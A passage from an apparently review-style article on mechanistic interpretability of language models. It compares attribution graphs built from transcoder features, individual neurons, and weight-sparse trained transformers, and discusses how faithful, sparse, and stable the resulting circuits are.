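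Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, look for low-dimensional signals that one part of a model writes and that cause a head to attend to a particular token. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes further training that makes a model's attention sparse. In one attribution graph of the resulting model, five key–query pairs carried 80% of the attribution from a group of "large" features to the prediction "small". A similar analysis of the original model gave a much more complicated circuit, but the simpler circuit belongs to a model that the researchers had altered.

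Many studies still leave attention out. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026), which uses the circuit-tracer library, treats attention as a constant. Mazur and colleagues do the same in their image model and leave the causes of the attention patterns to future work.

### Groups and labels chosen by hand

The diagrams in Ameisen and colleagues' paper use still larger units, which the researchers made by grouping features by hand. Depending on the claim they wanted to illustrate, they grouped features that respond to similar text, promote similar tokens or have similar edges. They generally wanted the features in a group to promote one another and to have effects of the same sign on later nodes.

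Grouping features makes sense when only a property they share matters for the prompt, as with the "digital" features in the acronym example. But a group's label can be more precise than its members. The group for Michael Jordan includes features for other celebrities and one feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to his name.

Labels can also be wrong. In the study of addition, the researchers could check each feature on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, and they found numerous mistakes in the labels they had given features from ordinary text alone. For instance, they had labelled one feature as detecting any sum ending in 5, when it detects only a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. They point out that such mistakes must be much harder to avoid for subjects like refusal, where no complete set of cases exists.

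The researchers tested the simplified diagrams by intervention, but deliberately didn't measure whether the diagrams are sufficient. They usually changed a whole group at once, tried several ranges of layers and reported the range with the largest effect. Such a test can show that a group as a whole has roughly the expected effect, but not that each member belongs there or that the omitted nodes were unimportant. Choosing the best range also makes the test more likely to succeed. Ameisen and colleagues describe the validation as very coarse.

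### The same model drawn in neurons

The model's own neurons are an obvious alternative to learned features, which cause many complications. Researchers have mostly avoided using neurons because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that neurons nevertheless give circuits as small and faithful as those built from learned features.

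Their main tests used Llama 3.1 8B and four kinds of sentence in which a verb must agree with its subject, such as "The secretaries near the cars have". For each kind, they scored the units on 300 pairs of sentences, each pair having one sentence with a singular subject and one with a plural, and tested the circuits on 40 other pairs. They measured the difference between the logits of the two verb forms and replaced everything outside the circuit with its average value.

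A feed-forward block first computes the activations of its neurons, each with its own non-linear function, and then multiplies them by a matrix to produce an output vector. With the same model, sentences and scoring method, circuits made from the coordinates of this vector were about 100 times as large as circuits made from the neurons. This is probably because one neuron typically changes thousands of output coordinates, so a signal that involves few neurons looks spread out in the output vector.

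Circuit size also depended on the scoring method. With integrated gradients, neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than circuits made from sparse autoencoder features (features trained to reconstruct a model's internal states). Arora and colleagues eliminated this difference with RelP, the relevance patching method that Li and Subramani also used. Like edge attribution patching, RelP multiplies the change between the two prompts by a gradient, but it calculates that gradient in a simplified copy of the model that treats attention weights, normalisation factors and part of each neuron's non-linear function as constants.

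RelP also halves gradients wherever the model multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. Suppose a neuron multiplies 2 by 3 to get 6. The gradient for each factor is the other factor, so each value times its gradient is 6, for a total of 12. Halving the gradients reduces each score to 3, so the scores add up to the neuron's activation of 6. This keeps the total score the same from layer to layer. RelP needs one backward pass, while integrated gradients took ten in these experiments.

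With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness. Removing only those neurons eliminated nearly all of the behaviour. Arora and colleagues count a neuron separately at each token, so in a three-token sentence the 200 are about one in 7,000 of the available neurons. Their additional results on two Gemma 2 models support the same conclusion.

They also repeated a well-known example from the earlier work on attribution graphs, in which a model must name the capital of the state containing Dallas. Automatic tracing found 257 neurons in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers then picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital", which matched those in the earlier graph of Haiku. Steering any of the groups except "state" changed the top answer.

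Graphs of two different models, drawn in two different kinds of unit, gave similar groups, which is encouraging. But the researchers already knew which groups to look for, and they left out 234 of the 257 neurons by hand, in addition to 12 they had excluded from all the circuits. A test of a single neuron avoids some of this problem. Changing the strength of only one "say a capital" neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital on most of 50 similar questions.

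### Few neurons but many edges

The claim of sparsity in the paper's title applies mainly to the nodes. To study edges, Arora and colleagues began with the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, which can form about 500,000 pairs. They needed roughly 100,000 edges to exceed 80% faithfulness. They describe this as 10% of the candidates, but it would be at least 20% of their stated maximum of 500,000. Either way, there are far too many edges for an analyst to read, even when the important neurons fit on a page or two.

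The test also leaves the attention heads running and moving information, because only feed-forward neurons count as nodes. The result is best understood as showing that 200 neurons are enough if attention works normally and every other neuron outputs its average value. A circuit that also had to include the necessary heads would be larger.

This helps explain why the result is compatible with the first study by Kervadec and colleagues, which found that computation was generally dense. Their graphs had to reproduce the model's full output distribution on ordinary text with deleted edges set to zero, while Arora and colleagues' circuits only had to preserve the choice between two verb forms.

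Counts in one unit can't be converted into counts in another either. One edge from a feed-forward block carries the combined output of 14,336 neurons, so a graph with few such edges can contain a huge number of active neurons. Conversely, if 1,000 neurons each influence all the neurons in later layers, the graph has few nodes relative to the size of the model but hundreds of thousands of edges. A claim that the computation is sparse means little unless it specifies the unit being counted and the behaviour being studied.

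### When a feature is really a neuron

Ameisen and colleagues had also compared features with neurons, and features performed much better. Arora and colleagues object that the earlier comparison selected neurons by how active they were, instead of tracing their effects on the output. Later in 2026, Shabalin and Piotrowski found in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* that the two kinds of unit overlap more than either side might suggest.

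Shabalin and Piotrowski examined 13 openly available transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. They called a feature a neuron feature if the directions it reads from and writes to the residual stream both had a cosine similarity above about 0.6 or 0.7 with those of the same neuron. Neuron features were a small share of all features but accounted for roughly half of all activations in late layers. In attribution graphs, they made up at least 40% of the late-layer nodes for every transcoder except one, which had about 38%.

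Pruning hardly changed the proportion of neuron features in late layers. In Gemma 3 4B, they made up 56% to 61% of the nodes whether the graph had 10 or 100 features per token. In early layers, they made up at most a third, and stricter pruning reduced their share. So the late part of a feature graph may often be close to a neuron graph, while the early part depends more on what the transcoder learned.

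Other features are less stable. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained transcoders from different random starting points and looked for features with a close match in another run. Features that had a match accounted for only about 30% of activations in transcoders with 32,000 features, and 14% in those with a million. Training the transcoder again could therefore replace most of the nodes in a graph, even with the same model, prompt and pruning threshold. The new nodes might do similar work, but a list of nodes wouldn't show that.

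At the smaller size, 78% of the features with a match were neuron features. At a million, only 48% were, so neurons don't account for all the structure that recurs between runs.

Neither neurons nor transcoder features are better on every test. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons in each block and trained a small linear correction for the output. The resulting model matched the original's predictions more closely (by KL divergence) than a model with transcoders did, but it reconstructed the block outputs less accurately. They take this as evidence that some of what transcoders learn improves reconstruction without affecting the model's behaviour. In attribution graphs with 10 to 100 units per token, one family of transcoders had higher replacement scores than neurons, but another did not.

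Features are clearly better than neurons at detecting narrow patterns. In a test on 1,500 two-word phrases, the strongest example for the best-matching transcoder feature contained the right phrase about 76% of the time, while this almost never happened for neurons. A neuron graph may therefore need many nodes to represent what a feature graph shows with one.

### Models with sparse connections of their own

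Features and neurons are both ways of describing a finished model. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI instead trained transformers with most weights held at zero. They point out that circuits built from learned features may reflect the chosen abstraction as well as the model's true mechanisms, and their training method is meant to reduce the need for such abstractions.

Training keeps only the largest weights in each matrix after every step and sets the rest to zero. The number kept falls gradually over the first half of training. Activations are also mildly sparse, with about a quarter non-zero at each node location. The models are small and trained only on Python code.

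The researchers tested them on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that reached a loss of 0.15. If the loss is in nats, the usual unit, that corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer.

Their nodes are as small as single neurons and single channels of an attention head. To find a circuit, they train on/off masks, as edge pruning does, but for nodes instead of edges. A node that is switched off is fixed at its average activation over the training data. After pruning, they adjust the scale and offset of the circuit's final logits, though they say it's unclear whether this is justified in general. Training masks gave much smaller circuits than selecting nodes by attribution scores.

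At any given task loss, circuits in a weight-sparse model had about one sixteenth as many edges as those in an ordinary model with similar loss on its training data. An edge here is a non-zero weight between two retained nodes, so part of the difference comes directly from the weight-sparse model having fewer non-zero weights. For example, if ten neurons all take input from the same ten channels, an ordinary model has 100 edges between them, but a model with only two non-zero weights per neuron has 20 edges between the same 20 nodes. The reduction in edges is real, because the missing connections are absent from the model itself, but it doesn't mean that the model uses one sixteenth as many neurons.

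The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first feed-forward block, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another detects whether it is single or double. Later, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where that signal determines the closing mark. The circuit includes the reason the head attends where it does, which a standard attribution graph would leave out. The circuit's main components have only 41 connections to the whole network, including the nine in the circuit.

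The explanations for more complex tasks were less tidy. For a task that requires counting nested brackets, the simplified explanation uses six channels with 283 connections to the rest of the network. It leaves out another 11 attention channels and 48 neurons, which have 1,217 more connections. The researchers also merged parts that seemed redundant and rescaled the remaining ones to compensate. So even a model with sparse weights may need some simplifying by hand before people can follow it.

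The explanation led to a useful prediction. If the model averages a bracket signal over all the text so far, as the circuit indicates, a long list should dilute the signal and cause mistakes. The full model did make such mistakes, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. This suggests that ordinary models may count brackets in a related way, although different mechanisms can share a weakness.

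Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse-weight models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation for training and use as ordinary models of similar ability. For a fixed total number of weights, setting more of them to zero makes circuits smaller but predictions worse. Larger models improve this trade-off, but the researchers found it hard to keep the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They think sparse-weight models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

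The model's own connections are sparse, whatever threshold an analyst later chooses, because the training procedure forced them to be. Their sparsity therefore doesn't show whether ordinary training produces sparse connections too. The direct comparison suggests that it doesn't, since the ordinary models needed circuits about 16 times as large for the same tasks.

Gao and colleagues tried to connect the two by training a weight-sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with learned maps, called bridges, that translate between their internal states. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model, which became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single mark. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. The researchers call these results preliminary. The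 tests show that a signal in the sparse model can correspond to one in the ordinary model, but many arrangements of weights could produce and use the same signal, and most needn't be sparse.
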